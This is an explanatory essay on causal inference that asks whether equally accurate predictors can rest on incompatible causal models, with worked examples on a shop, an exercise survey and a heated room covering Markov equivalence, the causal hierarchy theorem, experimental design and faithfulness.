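# Can two equally accurate predictors carry incompatible causal models of the world?

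## What it means for a predictor to carry a causal model

A predictor is any system that outputs a value or a probability for something unobserved, given what it has observed. Weather models, language models and human forecasters are all predictors. A causal model also gives the effects of changing something from outside the system. A predictor can make good predictions without a correct causal model, and two predictors with identical track records can rest on causal models that contradict each other. People can't see the contradiction if they only observe, but it matters when they use the predictions to decide what to do.

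Suppose two forecasters, Vera and Tom, study the weekly records of a shop. The shop advertises in half of all weeks, and sales are high in 60% of the weeks with advertising and 40% of the weeks without. Both forecasters know these figures, so they make the same predictions about a week's sales from its advertising, and about its advertising from its sales. Vera thinks that advertising raises sales, while Tom thinks that high sales leave the owner with spare money, which she spends on advertising in the same week. If the owner decided to advertise every week regardless of sales, Vera would expect high sales in 60% of weeks, but Tom would expect 50%, the same as before. More records from weeks in which the owner advertised as she used to would not show which of them is right.

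### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

The joint distribution of a set of variables gives a probability to every combination of their values. For the shop, the probabilities are 0.3 for advertising with high sales, 0.2 for advertising with low sales, 0.2 for high sales without advertising, and 0.3 for neither. These numbers come from an example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025). Vera and Tom agree on all four numbers but disagree about the causal graph, in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. Vera draws an arrow from advertising to sales, while Tom draws one from sales to advertising.

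A variable's direct causes in the graph are its parents. The Markov condition ties the graph to the distribution: given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that does not lie downstream of it. Under this condition the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Vera writes the shop's distribution as P(advertising) × P(sales | advertising), and Tom writes it as P(sales) × P(advertising | sales). Both products give the same four probabilities.

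An intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and so cuts the arrows that normally determine it. In the formula, that variable's factor drops out and every other factor stays as it was. The result is the truncated factorisation:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over all i except j, if xⱼ = x, and 0 otherwise

When the owner decides to advertise every week, Vera deletes P(advertising) and keeps P(sales | advertising), which gives 60%. Tom deletes P(advertising | sales) and keeps P(sales), which gives 50%. A causal world model is a model that gives distributions under intervention as well as under passive observation.

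*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses medical examples to illustrate the usual ladder of three kinds of question. Observational questions, P(y | x), include how likely a disease is given a symptom. Interventional questions, P(y | do(x)), include whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened had the patient acted differently, given what the patient did and what followed. Answers higher up the ladder determine those lower down, since observation is an intervention that sets nothing, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out. But by the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates, agreement at one level does not generally guarantee agreement at the levels above it.

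Two causal models can predict the same results from an intervention but disagree about counterfactuals. Suppose that in a randomised trial of aspirin for headaches, half of those given aspirin recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure one half of the patients and prevent recovery in the other half. Both accounts predict the trial exactly. But a patient who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it under the first account, and would still have the headache under the second.

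### Three ways to carry a causal model

Few predictors include an explicit causal graph, so we need to define what it means for a predictor to "carry" a causal model. Researchers have used at least three definitions, and each requires different evidence.

On one reading, a system carries a causal model if its answers to questions about interventions imply one. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, apply this idea to a decision maker who ranks possible interventions. Suppose a central banker is indifferent between setting the interest rate to 5% and setting it to 5% while also fixing unemployment at 6%. She then acts as though the 5% rate alone would bring unemployment to 6%. They prove that a ranking satisfies five axioms exactly when it matches a ranking by expected utility under some causal model, with some probabilities for background conditions and some utility for outcomes.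 The model is unique, over the background conditions she considers possible, only if every such test of indifference singles out one value. If she does not care which of two outcomes follows, we cannot tell from her choices which one she expects. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives different axioms, under which preferences determine a unique graph.

For an artificial system, the corresponding evidence is a large set of answers about interventions, along with a check that they are consistent with each other. Consistent answers can still be false, as with Vera and Tom, who both pass the check even though at most one of them is right about the shop.

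On another reading, whether a system carries a causal model depends on what it can do when conditions change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that face many distribution shifts, meaning differences between the situation an agent learned in and the one it acts in. It measures an agent by its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. If regret stays below a bound across a large enough set of shifts, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the data-generating process from the agent's behaviour, and for an optimal agent the recovered model is exact. The recovered model describes the environment's real structure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of result with older theorems in decision theory, which fit a set of beliefs to an agent's choices whether or not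 the beliefs are true. On this reading, the evidence that a predictor carries a causal model is its performance under many shifts, and a score from the original conditions alone has almost no bearing on the question.

On the remaining reading, a predictor carries a causal model if its internal computation uses variables that play the causal roles. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) explains why behaviour cannot establish this. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and few people would say that it models the game. The paper's criterion requires a simple function, often linear, that maps the network's internal activations to some simplified state of the world. Such a function is not enough, because the later layers may ignore the part of the activations that contains the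 information.

Li and colleagues therefore add an intervention test. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the text's sentiment. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues call such a representation a causal world model, but "causal" here describes its effect on the network's output. They leave the modelling of actions and their results to future work. A network could thus have a sentiment neuron that affects its output and still not represent what causes sentiment. To show that the computation mirrors a causal graph, researchers must also show that the internal variables affect one another as the graph requires. Work on circuits and alignment maps aims to do this.

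### The objection from passive prediction

A sceptic can reply that a passive predictor holds only conditional probabilities, such as P(sales | advertising), and so makes no causal claim. Pearl (2018) states the principle behind this reply in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*: purely statistical data are not enough to answer a question about an intervention, such as what will happen if a seller doubles the price. Someone who knew only the shop's four probabilities would have no reason to side with Vera or with Tom.

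The objection is correct for a bare table of probabilities. It is much weaker against systems that people train and then use, partly because passive data can include the effects of actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) states when a prediction conditional on an action is also a prediction about intervening. Either the action must have been random, or no unmeasured factor can influence both the action and the outcome once the state is known. Every action must also have some chance of occurring in each relevant state, and the recorded actions must be of the same kind as the ones someone would carry out. Otherwise, the prediction is "only a predictive conditional".

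The difference matters in practice when a predictor starts to act. Suppose a model has learned from the records of a doctor who saw test results that the records omit. If the model now chooses a treatment and conditions on its own choice, it treats the choice as evidence about the missing results, as though the doctor had made it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls the resulting errors delusions. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, its estimate of the missing results stays the same. When the model can observe the test results, the two calculations agree.

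Passive training can also teach a system how to discover causal links by experiment. Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents to imitate experts who experimented and then exploited what they had found. At test time, when the agents could intervene for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that never appeared in the training data. Language models did something similar when prompted with a few examples of experiments, explanations and reasoning. This does not contradict Pearl, since the agents got the missing information from their own interventions. But the fact that a system was trained only to predict is a poor guide to how it can handle causal questions. A neural network also returns an output for any input in the right format, including one that only an intervention could produce, so it implicitly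 makes predictions about interventions even if nobody intended that during training.

### Equal accuracy and incompatibility

Two predictors are equally accurate when they have the same expected loss on the data distribution used for testing, where loss penalizes the gap between prediction and outcome. Equally accurate predictors can still make different predictions, since two forecasters who err on different days can have the same average loss. Vera and Tom match exactly in every case, but neural networks usually match only approximately, on a finite test set.

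Two causal models are incompatible when they predict different results for at least one intervention and renaming variables cannot remove the difference. Models that differ only in their counterfactuals, like the two accounts of the aspirin trial, are compatible in this sense.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, show how much two equally accurate models can disagree. They measure error as the share of permitted interventional questions that a model answers wrongly. If two candidates fit the data equally well but disagree on 40% of those questions, any learner's answers must differ from at least one candidate's on at least 20% of them, and that candidate may be the true one. In general, the learner's worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between candidates that the data have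 not ruled out. If the candidates differ on configurations that passive observation never produces, no amount of further passive data can bring this bound to zero.

One experiment used images of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 training examples, ordinary convolutional networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited individual digits. The networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. A procedure that picks edits on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what each network was responding to. The certificate depends on the true explanation being among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied, certificates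 that covered interventions on that unit could be invalid without warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

Two models can differ without conflicting. Kori and Russo imagine a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model stores the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and another does the reverse. If the targets of the actions are swapped to match, the two models can give identical predictions and decisions. Kori and Russo allow for such differences in their definition of identifiability, which concerns whether a kind of evidence fixes a model uniquely. A class of models is identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two members that produce the same observable distribution are equivalent under that relation. The relation has to preserve whatever the user needs. Swapping slots preserves the effects of actions,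 but Markov-equivalent graphs, which imply the same conditional independences, can disagree about those effects.

A finer description is also compatible with a coarser one. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) compares a model with the single equation E = C to one with the equations E = D and D = C. The second has an extra link, but both give the same answers to questions about only C and E. Beckers counts two deterministic models without cycles as equivalent only if they agree on all essential causal information about the variables they share. If they have exactly the same variables, the models must be identical.

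Beckers requires more than agreement about interventions on the shared variables to count two models as the same. In a simplified version of one of his examples, E occurs if A or C does. A finer model adds a variable B, which occurs if A does and C does not, and lets E occur if B or C does. No intervention on A, C or E can distinguish the two models. Beckers still counts them as different because he also asks whether A alone leads to E through a chain of steps, each guaranteed whatever values the other variables take. A does so in one step in the coarser model, but in the finer model A brings about B only if C is absent, so A alone does not guarantee even the first step. The two models do not conflict by the definition of incompatibility above, though discovering B would give an experimenter something new to test.

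### Which actions count as interventions?

This assumes that people can recognise an intervention when they carry one out. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this is simple, and illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, and finds that A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, A's distribution stays the same, and she says this confirms her view. Someone who thinks B causes A could have dismissed the second trial by saying that Omar had also intervened on A.

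Sofia's rule is circular, although its conditions sound reasonable. It counts an action as an intervention on B if the action gives B the required value, leaves the other conditional distributions as they are in the model, and creates no new dependences. An action meets these conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction, so a mismatch shows only that the action was some other intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule every causal model that fits the passive data passes every test. They also prove that any rule meeting four plausible demands must be this circular one. Two of these demands are that anything that behaves like an intervention counts as that intervention, and that no action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.

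A tester has to give up at least one of the demands, for instance by insisting that each action changes a single variable and rejecting the model if the results do not fit. In a worked example by Jørgensen and colleagues, a measure of heart disease rises by 2 for each unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL cholesterol. A model fitted to passive data, with total cholesterol as the only cause, predicts a rise of one half per unit. An action that adds one unit of LDL raises total cholesterol by 1 and the disease measure by 2. This result refutes the model if the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. Under the circular rule, the action counts as an intervention on cholesterol and heart disease together, so the result does not refute the model.

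Even a strict rule depends on which actions are available. Suppose advertising does raise sales, as Vera thinks, but every way of forcing sales up or down also shifts the advertising, to 60% of weeks when sales are high and 40% when they are low, and every way of switching advertising on or off also resets sales to 50%. Tom's graph then predicts every result correctly and Vera's does not, although she is right about the cause. Jørgensen and colleagues construct such a reversal with these same numbers. A coin toss that decided whether the shop advertised, and affected nothing else, would show that Vera is right. Judging that the toss affects nothing else requires knowledge of the shop, because neither graph contains that information.

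Jørgensen and colleagues consider artificial neural networks an exception. An experimenter can set a neuron's activation directly, and the network's wiring determines which neurons affect which. An intervention inside a network is therefore much less ambiguous than one on cholesterol or sales.

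## Three causal graphs that fit the same data

Vera and Tom disagreed about only two variables, and passive data could not support one over the other. With three variables, passive data can rule out some causal graphs, but often several still fit the data equally well.

Suppose a survey records whether people exercise (X), sleep well (Y) and are in a good mood (Z). Half the people sleep well. Of the good sleepers, 80% exercise and 80% are in a good mood. Of the bad sleepers, 20% exercise and 20% are in a good mood. Within each group, exercise and mood are independent. These facts determine the share of people with each of the eight combinations of answers. For example, 32% of people (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) sleep well, exercise and are in a good mood.

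Three simple causal stories fit the survey. Exercise may improve sleep, which then improves mood. This is the chain, X → Y → Z. Sleep may give people the energy to exercise and also improve their mood, which is the fork, X ← Y → Z. Or a good mood may help people sleep, and sleep may give them the energy to exercise, which is the reverse chain, X ← Y ← Z. Each graph splits the joint distribution in its own way:

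Chain: P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | y)

Fork: P(y) × P(x | y) × P(z | y)

Reverse chain: P(z) × P(y | z) × P(x | y)

The three products are equal because P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y) both equal P(x, y), and the same goes for y and z. Forecasters with different graphs would therefore make identical predictions about the people in the survey. If they learned that someone exercises, they would all put the chance of a good mood at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

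If a programme makes everyone exercise, the chain predicts that 80% of people will sleep well and 68% will be in a good mood. Under the other two graphs, exercise affects nothing, so the share of people in a good mood stays at 50%. Making everyone sleep well would produce a different combination of exercise and good-mood rates under each graph.

| | Chain | Fork | Reverse chain |
|---|---|---|---|
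| Good mood among people who exercise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Good mood under do(X = 1) | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exercise under do(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Good mood under do(Y = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Someone who wants to improve people's moods should promote exercise or sleep if the chain is right, but only sleep if the fork is right. If the reverse chain is right, neither will help.

### Which graphs are equivalent?

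The survey does exclude X → Y ← Z, in which exercise and mood both affect sleep and have no other connection. Sleep is then an unshielded collider, meaning that two arrows meet at it and no arrow joins exercise and mood. Under this graph exercise and mood are independent, so 25% of people should both exercise and be in a good mood, but 34% of people in the survey do. A collider also normally makes its causes dependent within each sleep group. For example, if exercise and good mood each improved sleep, good sleepers who did not exercise would be more likely than other good sleepers to be in a good mood. The survey shows no such dependence.

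Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave the general rule for when two graphs are equivalent, meaning that each can produce every distribution the other can, with suitable probabilities. They are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (pairs of variables joined by an arrow in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits Frydenberg with the theorem as well.

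We can see why it holds by thinking of dependence as flowing along the paths of a graph. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or a fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless someone conditions on it or on one of its effects. A set of variables separates two others if conditioning on it blocks every path between them, and the two are then independent given that set.

Conditioning on other variables can't separate two adjacent variables, because it can't block the arrow between them. If two variables are not adjacent, conditioning on the parents of both always separates them. A full list of the independences therefore determines which variables are adjacent, and it also determines the unshielded colliders. Suppose A and B are both adjacent to C but not to each other. If C is a collider between them, no set that separates A from B contains C. Otherwise, every such set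 does. Graphs that imply the same independences must therefore have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Verma and Pearl prove the converse by induction, showing that when two graphs share both features, every open path in one has a corresponding open path in the other, so the graphs imply the same independences.

A single arrow from V to W can be reversed without leaving the class exactly when W's other parents are the same as V's parents. Chickering proved this in 1995, and *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) builds on it. In the chain, X → Y meets this condition because X has no parents and Y's only parent is X, and reversing it gives the fork. Y → Z does not meet it, because Y has a parent, X, that Z lacks, and reversing it would create the excluded collider. In the fork, Y → Z meets the condition, and reversing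 it gives the reverse chain.

Passive data sometimes determine the direction of every arrow. Suppose caffeine and street noise are independent of each other, both affect sleep, and sleep affects mood. Sleep is now an unshielded collider, which fixes the direction of the arrows from caffeine and noise. The arrow from sleep to mood is also fixed, because reversing it would create new unshielded colliders.

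These conclusions assume faithfulness, which means that independences come from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. A graph with arrows between every pair of the three survey variables can fit any distribution. It fits this one if its probabilities happen to make exercise and mood independent given sleep. Verma and Pearl cite a proof that such cancellations have probability zero when the probabilities are chosen at random, although a thermostat can produce them by design.

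### How many graphs fit?

There are 25 possible graphs on three variables and 543 on four. *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* (2012) reports that they fall into 11 and 185 equivalence classes, so the average class has two or three members. The average stays small in larger graphs. Schmid and Sly proved in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) that it never exceeds a fixed constant if every graph is equally likely. The largest classes are much bigger. The n! graphs on n variables in which every pair is adjacent are all equivalent, so for ten variables this class has 3,628,800 graphs.

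Jahn and colleagues show that the average class is small only if every graph is equally likely, no hidden variable affects two of the recorded variables, and there are no feedback loops. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes the average class exponentially large.

If every graph is equally likely, nearly all of them are dense, with arrows between a large share of the pairs. Jahn and colleagues expect useful real-world causal structures to be sparse. They consider random graphs in which each possible arrow appears with a small probability p, with loops excluded. When p lies between 6/n and a level well below 1/log n, a large graph almost certainly has at least

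2^(c / (p × (log(1/p))²))

equivalents, for some constant c. If variables have a fixed number of neighbours on average, 1/p grows in proportion to the number of variables, so the class grows almost exponentially with it.

The proof uses variables whose only parent has no parents of its own. The arrow from the parent to such a variable is reversible, like X → Y in the chain. If k of these arrows share no endpoints, each can point either way regardless of the rest, which gives 2^k graphs. Twenty such arrows give more than a million graphs, and large sparse graphs contain many such arrows.

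With hidden common causes, it may be impossible to tell from passive data even which variables are directly connected. Suppose exercise affects sleep, sleep affects mood, and unrecorded stress affects both sleep and mood. Adding a direct arrow from exercise to mood would then change none of the independences among the recorded variables. Such structures are so common in random graphs that the average class of graphs with the same independences has at least 2^(cn²) members, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant. When feedback loops are possible, reversing a loop leaves the independences unchanged if the arrows that enter it shift by one variable, and the average class has at least 2^(cn) members.

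These bounds describe large graphs, and Jahn and colleagues call for numerical work on small ones. *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* found that most sparse classes leave few arrows undirected, which seems to point the other way, but that study counts each class once, however many graphs it contains. Jahn and colleagues pick graphs at random, so they draw from large classes more often. Their count is more relevant to someone who wants to know how many rivals the true graph has.

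### The causal hierarchy theorem

Markov equivalence compares graphs without hidden causes. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result about structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents and of unobserved background factors that follow a probability distribution. Observation, intervention and counterfactuals form the three levels of the causal hierarchy, from lowest to highest. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse.

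"Almost never" here means that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, just as a line has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one of these exceptions.

In one example, Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain with its reverse. In a version adapted to the survey, half of people exercise, sleep matches exercise except with probability a, and mood matches sleep except with probability b. Under do(X = 1), the probability of a good mood is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) in the chain and 1/2 in the reverse chain. With a = b = 0.2, these are the survey's 0.68 and 0.5. The two answers coincide only if a or b is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero if a and b are picked at random.

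The word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. If a lamp is lit exactly when its switch is on, with no randomness, experiments determine the counterfactuals too. Observation never determines all the effects of interventions, whatever the true model is. Whenever the data contain any dependence, a rival model can attribute all of it to a hidden cause. For the survey, the hidden cause could be genetic, with eight types of people, one for each combination of answers, in the observed proportions. Exercise, sleep and mood would then have no effect on each other. This model predicts the survey perfectly, but under do(Y = 1) it leaves both exercise and mood at 50%, which none of the three graphs does.

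More than one causal model can fit the data even when two variables are independent. In another of their examples, half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are independent in the records. Treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%, because the treatment would cure a quarter of all patients who never take it unless someone makes them.

As Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly, the theorem does not imply that every causal question is open or that causal inference is hopeless. Someone who knows that the fork is right can compute every interventional answer from the survey, but that knowledge has to come from outside the survey. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much can be missing in the worst case. In a family of models constructed for the purpose, a description of constant length is enough to answer observational questions, but interventional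 questions require further bits that even unlimited passive data do not supply. The number of these bits grows with the square of the number of variables.

### Clues in the noise

The survey gives only yes-or-no answers. With continuous measurements, the shape of the noise can sometimes reveal which way an arrow points.

Suppose people do up to one extra hour of exercise, with every amount equally likely. Their sleep rises by the same amount, plus a random extra of up to one hour that is unrelated to exercise. At every level of exercise, sleep varies over a range of one hour. But the range of exercise depends on how much longer someone slept. Someone who slept 0.1 hours longer did at most 0.1 hours of extra exercise, while someone who slept one hour longer could have done any amount up to an hour. A model in which exercise equals a multiple of sleep plus independent noise cannot reproduce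 this pattern, so a researcher who assumes that noise is independent of causes will conclude that exercise affects sleep.

This clue disappears if exercise and the noise both follow a normal (Gaussian) bell curve, because the spread is then constant in both directions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that a learner can recover any model with linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes from passive data alone. Curved relationships usually leave a similar asymmetry, even with Gaussian noise, if the noise is added to the effect of the cause.

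Noise can also help reveal the arrow's direction between yes-or-no variables, but not in the survey. Sleep matches exercise 80% of the time whichever answer one starts from, so "copy the cause, with a 20% chance of error" describes the arrow equally well in both directions. Suppose instead that 90% of people exercised and sleep still copied exercise with a 20% chance of error. A model with the arrow reversed would need an error rate of about 3% for good sleepers and 69% for bad sleepers. A researcher who expects a single error rate would reject that model.

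But a predictor with the wrong arrow can still be perfectly accurate if it lets the noise depend on the supposed cause, as with the two error rates here. The asymmetry favors one graph only if we assume that real noise is independent of real causes, and hidden common causes would undermine the argument.

### How many experiments does it take?

Experiments require weaker assumptions about the form of the causal mechanisms. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) works out which graphs a given set of experiments can distinguish. Two graphs remain indistinguishable exactly when they are Markov equivalent and, for each experiment, deleting the arrows into the manipulated variables leaves the same adjacencies in both. The result requires each variable to be unmanipulated in at least one data set, a condition that passive data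 always satisfy.

An experiment on exercise deletes any arrows into exercise. The chain has none, so it keeps both connections. The fork and the reverse chain each lose the connection between exercise and sleep and keep the one between sleep and mood, so this experiment cannot distinguish the fork from the reverse chain. An experiment on sleep leaves only the connection to mood in the chain, both connections in the fork, and only the connection to exercise in the reverse chain. It therefore distinguishes all three graphs, as the table of predictions showed.

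The experimenter doesn't need complete control over sleep. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) adds each intervention to the graph as an extra node with arrows into its targets, and compares adjacencies and unshielded colliders as before. Suppose a campaign for earlier bedtimes changes how people sleep without fixing it. Sleep becomes a collider between the campaign and exercise in the chain, and between the campaign and mood in the reverse chain, while the fork has no collider. Data from before and during the campaign would therefore distinguish the graphs, provided that the campaign affects exercise and mood only through sleep.

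*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments that are enough to identify any causal graph, assuming faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no feedback. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables. In the worst case, no strategy can succeed with fewer, even if it chooses each experiment in light of earlier results. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

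The saving comes from testing many pairs at once. To learn the direction of a possible arrow between two variables, an experimenter needs a trial that randomises exactly one of them. Suppose the experimenter numbers eight variables from 0 to 7 in binary, and each trial randomises those with a 1 in a given position. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so three trials are enough to test every pair this way. But if randomising W has no effect on V, V may still affect W. A fourth round, of passive observation, shows whether the two are adjacent.

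These counts ignore sampling error, since Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals the independences perfectly. They conjecture that N single-variable experiments would be enough when there are hidden common causes. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers random choices of single-variable experiments and allows hidden common causes, but assumes that changing a variable visibly shifts everything downstream of it. As the number of variables grows, the expected share of arrows with the wrong direction falls towards zero in dense random graphs, but the paper's bound on that share does not shrink in sparse ones. Some systems violate the assumption of visible shifts, because a controller can hide the effect of an experiment.

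### Mediation studies in psychology

Psychologists face this problem when they study mediation, in which a treatment affects an outcome partly through a third variable, the mediator. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, examine the standard mediation model. It has a direct arrow from treatment to outcome, which the chain from exercise to mood lacks. An arrow therefore joins every pair of variables, and six graphs fit equally well. The number rises to 25 if a hidden common cause may replace any arrow, and to 109 if hidden causes may also act alongside the arrows.

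Cintron and Thoemmes show why researchers can't choose between these models by reversing an arrow and checking which version gives a significant indirect effect, as some try to do. In their example, the treatment correlates 0.10 with the mediator and 0.74 with the outcome, and the mediator correlates 0.47 with the outcome. In the true model, the mediator affects the outcome with a coefficient of 0.40, and the indirect effect of the treatment is 0.04. Reversing that arrow raises the indirect effect to 0.65 but leaves the fit identical. A researcher who preferred the larger effect would pick the wrong model and wrongly expect a change in the mediator not to affect the outcome.

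Randomising the treatment can rule out most rival models. In a 2021 study by Shuman and colleagues, participants read about a randomly chosen type of protest, rated how constructively disruptive it was, and then reported how much they supported concessions to the protesters. In the published model, perceived disruption mediates the effect of protest type on support. By Cintron and Thoemmes's count, randomisation eliminates 104 of the 109 rivals. If we also assume that perceived disruption comes before support for concessions, three remain. In one of these, perceived disruption has no effect on support, and a hidden factor influences both. The experiment cannot exclude this possibility because it randomised the type of protest but not the perception of disruption.

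The other case, by Ruisch and colleagues (2021), had no randomisation. They measured people's taste papilla density, sensitivity to disgust and political conservatism, and fitted a model in which papillae affect politics through disgust. Papilla density may not come before politics, however, because a large longitudinal study attributed only 40% of its variation to genes and the rest to lifestyle factors such as smoking and drinking, which may be related to politics. Conservatism could also affect answers on the disgust scale, since some of its items touch on attitudes to sex education. Cintron and Thoemmes conclude that none of the 109 models can be ruled out. Ruisch and colleagues had warned against reading their model causally.

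## A heated room: causes hidden by control

The independences in the exercise survey ruled out some graphs because they came from the causal structure. In a heated room, an independence can also come from a heater that offsets the effect of the weather. A forecaster who infers the graph from such an independence will choose a wrong graph, and more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

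### Two effects that cancel

Suppose someone records three quantities each day, each as a difference from its average: how cold it is outside (X), how hard the heater runs (Y) and how warm the room is (Z). The heater has an outdoor sensor and runs harder in the cold. X follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the other two quantities follow these equations:

Y = 2X + e₁

Z = −3X + 1.5Y + e₂

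The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent and normal, also with variance 1. An extra unit of cold lowers the room temperature by 3 units through the walls. It also raises the heater's output by 2 units, which warms the room by 2 × 1.5 = 3 units. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 1.5e₁ + e₂. Room temperature is therefore independent of the cold outside, even though the cold has a large direct effect on it.

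Now suppose a forecaster believes in the graph X → Y ← Z, in which the weather and the room temperature have nothing to do with each other and both affect the heater. In this rival model Z has variance 3.25, and

Y = 2X + 0.46Z + e₃

where e₃ has variance of about 0.31 (the exact values are 6/13 and 4/13). Both models give X, Y and Z variances of 1, 5 and 3.25. Both give a covariance of 2 between X and Y, 1.5 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Z. These numbers determine the whole joint distribution, so the two models are exactly equally accurate.

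| | True model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average Z on days when X = 1 and Y = 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Average Z on days when X = 1, under do(Y = 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Average Z under do(Y = 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average Z under do(X = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average Y under do(Z = 1) | 0 | 0.46 |

The top row describes a cold day on which the heater runs at its average level. Both models predict a cold room. In the true model, the room is cold because the heater has not made up for the weather. In the rival, a warm room makes the heater run harder, so output that is low for a cold day is a sign that the room is cold. If someone turns the heater up by one unit, the true model predicts that the room will warm by 1.5 units and the rival predicts no change. An experiment on the outdoor temperature would not distinguish the two models.

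Faithfulness requires every independence in the data to come from the graph. The true graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independences, but the data contain one. The data are faithful to the rival graph instead. The two graphs are not Markov equivalent, and a learner that assumes faithfulness will reject the true graph.

Knowing the order of events would prevent the error. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) considers the same three-arrow graph and points out that with a known order, the task becomes ordinary estimation. Someone who knows that the weather affects the heater and that both affect the room can fit Z to X and Y, and will find the coefficients −3 and 1.5. Someone who knows about heaters would also doubt that a warm room makes a heater run harder. But the daily records don't include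 the order of events or how heaters work.

Some cancellations can be detected from passive data. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, discuss a well-known example about birth control pills. The pills raise the level of a blood-clotting chemical, which makes thrombosis more likely, but they also prevent pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects balance, taking the pill is independent of thrombosis. The pill and thrombosis are also independent given the chemical and pregnancy, because the pill acts only through them. By the earlier rule for colliders, the chemical should belong to every set that separates the pill from thrombosis or to none. Here the empty set separates them, and so does the set containing the chemical and pregnancy, so a learner can detect that no graph is faithful to the data.

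There is no such warning in the heated room. The cold affects the room temperature both directly and indirectly, and the two effects cancel, which hides the direct effect from the data without creating any contradiction.

### Are cancellations too rare to matter?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have probability zero when a model's parameters are drawn at random. For example, if the heater warmed the room by 1.49 per unit instead of 1.5, the weather and the room temperature would be slightly dependent. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, trace the probability-zero result to two theorems from the 1990s. Spirtes and colleagues proved one for linear models with normal noise, and Meek proved the other for variables with finitely many values.

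The heated room shows why. X and Z are independent only if the direct effect plus the product of the two effects along the indirect path equals zero. The combinations of coefficients that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has no volume. A graph with finitely many variables has finitely many such equations, so its unfaithful combinations together have no volume either.

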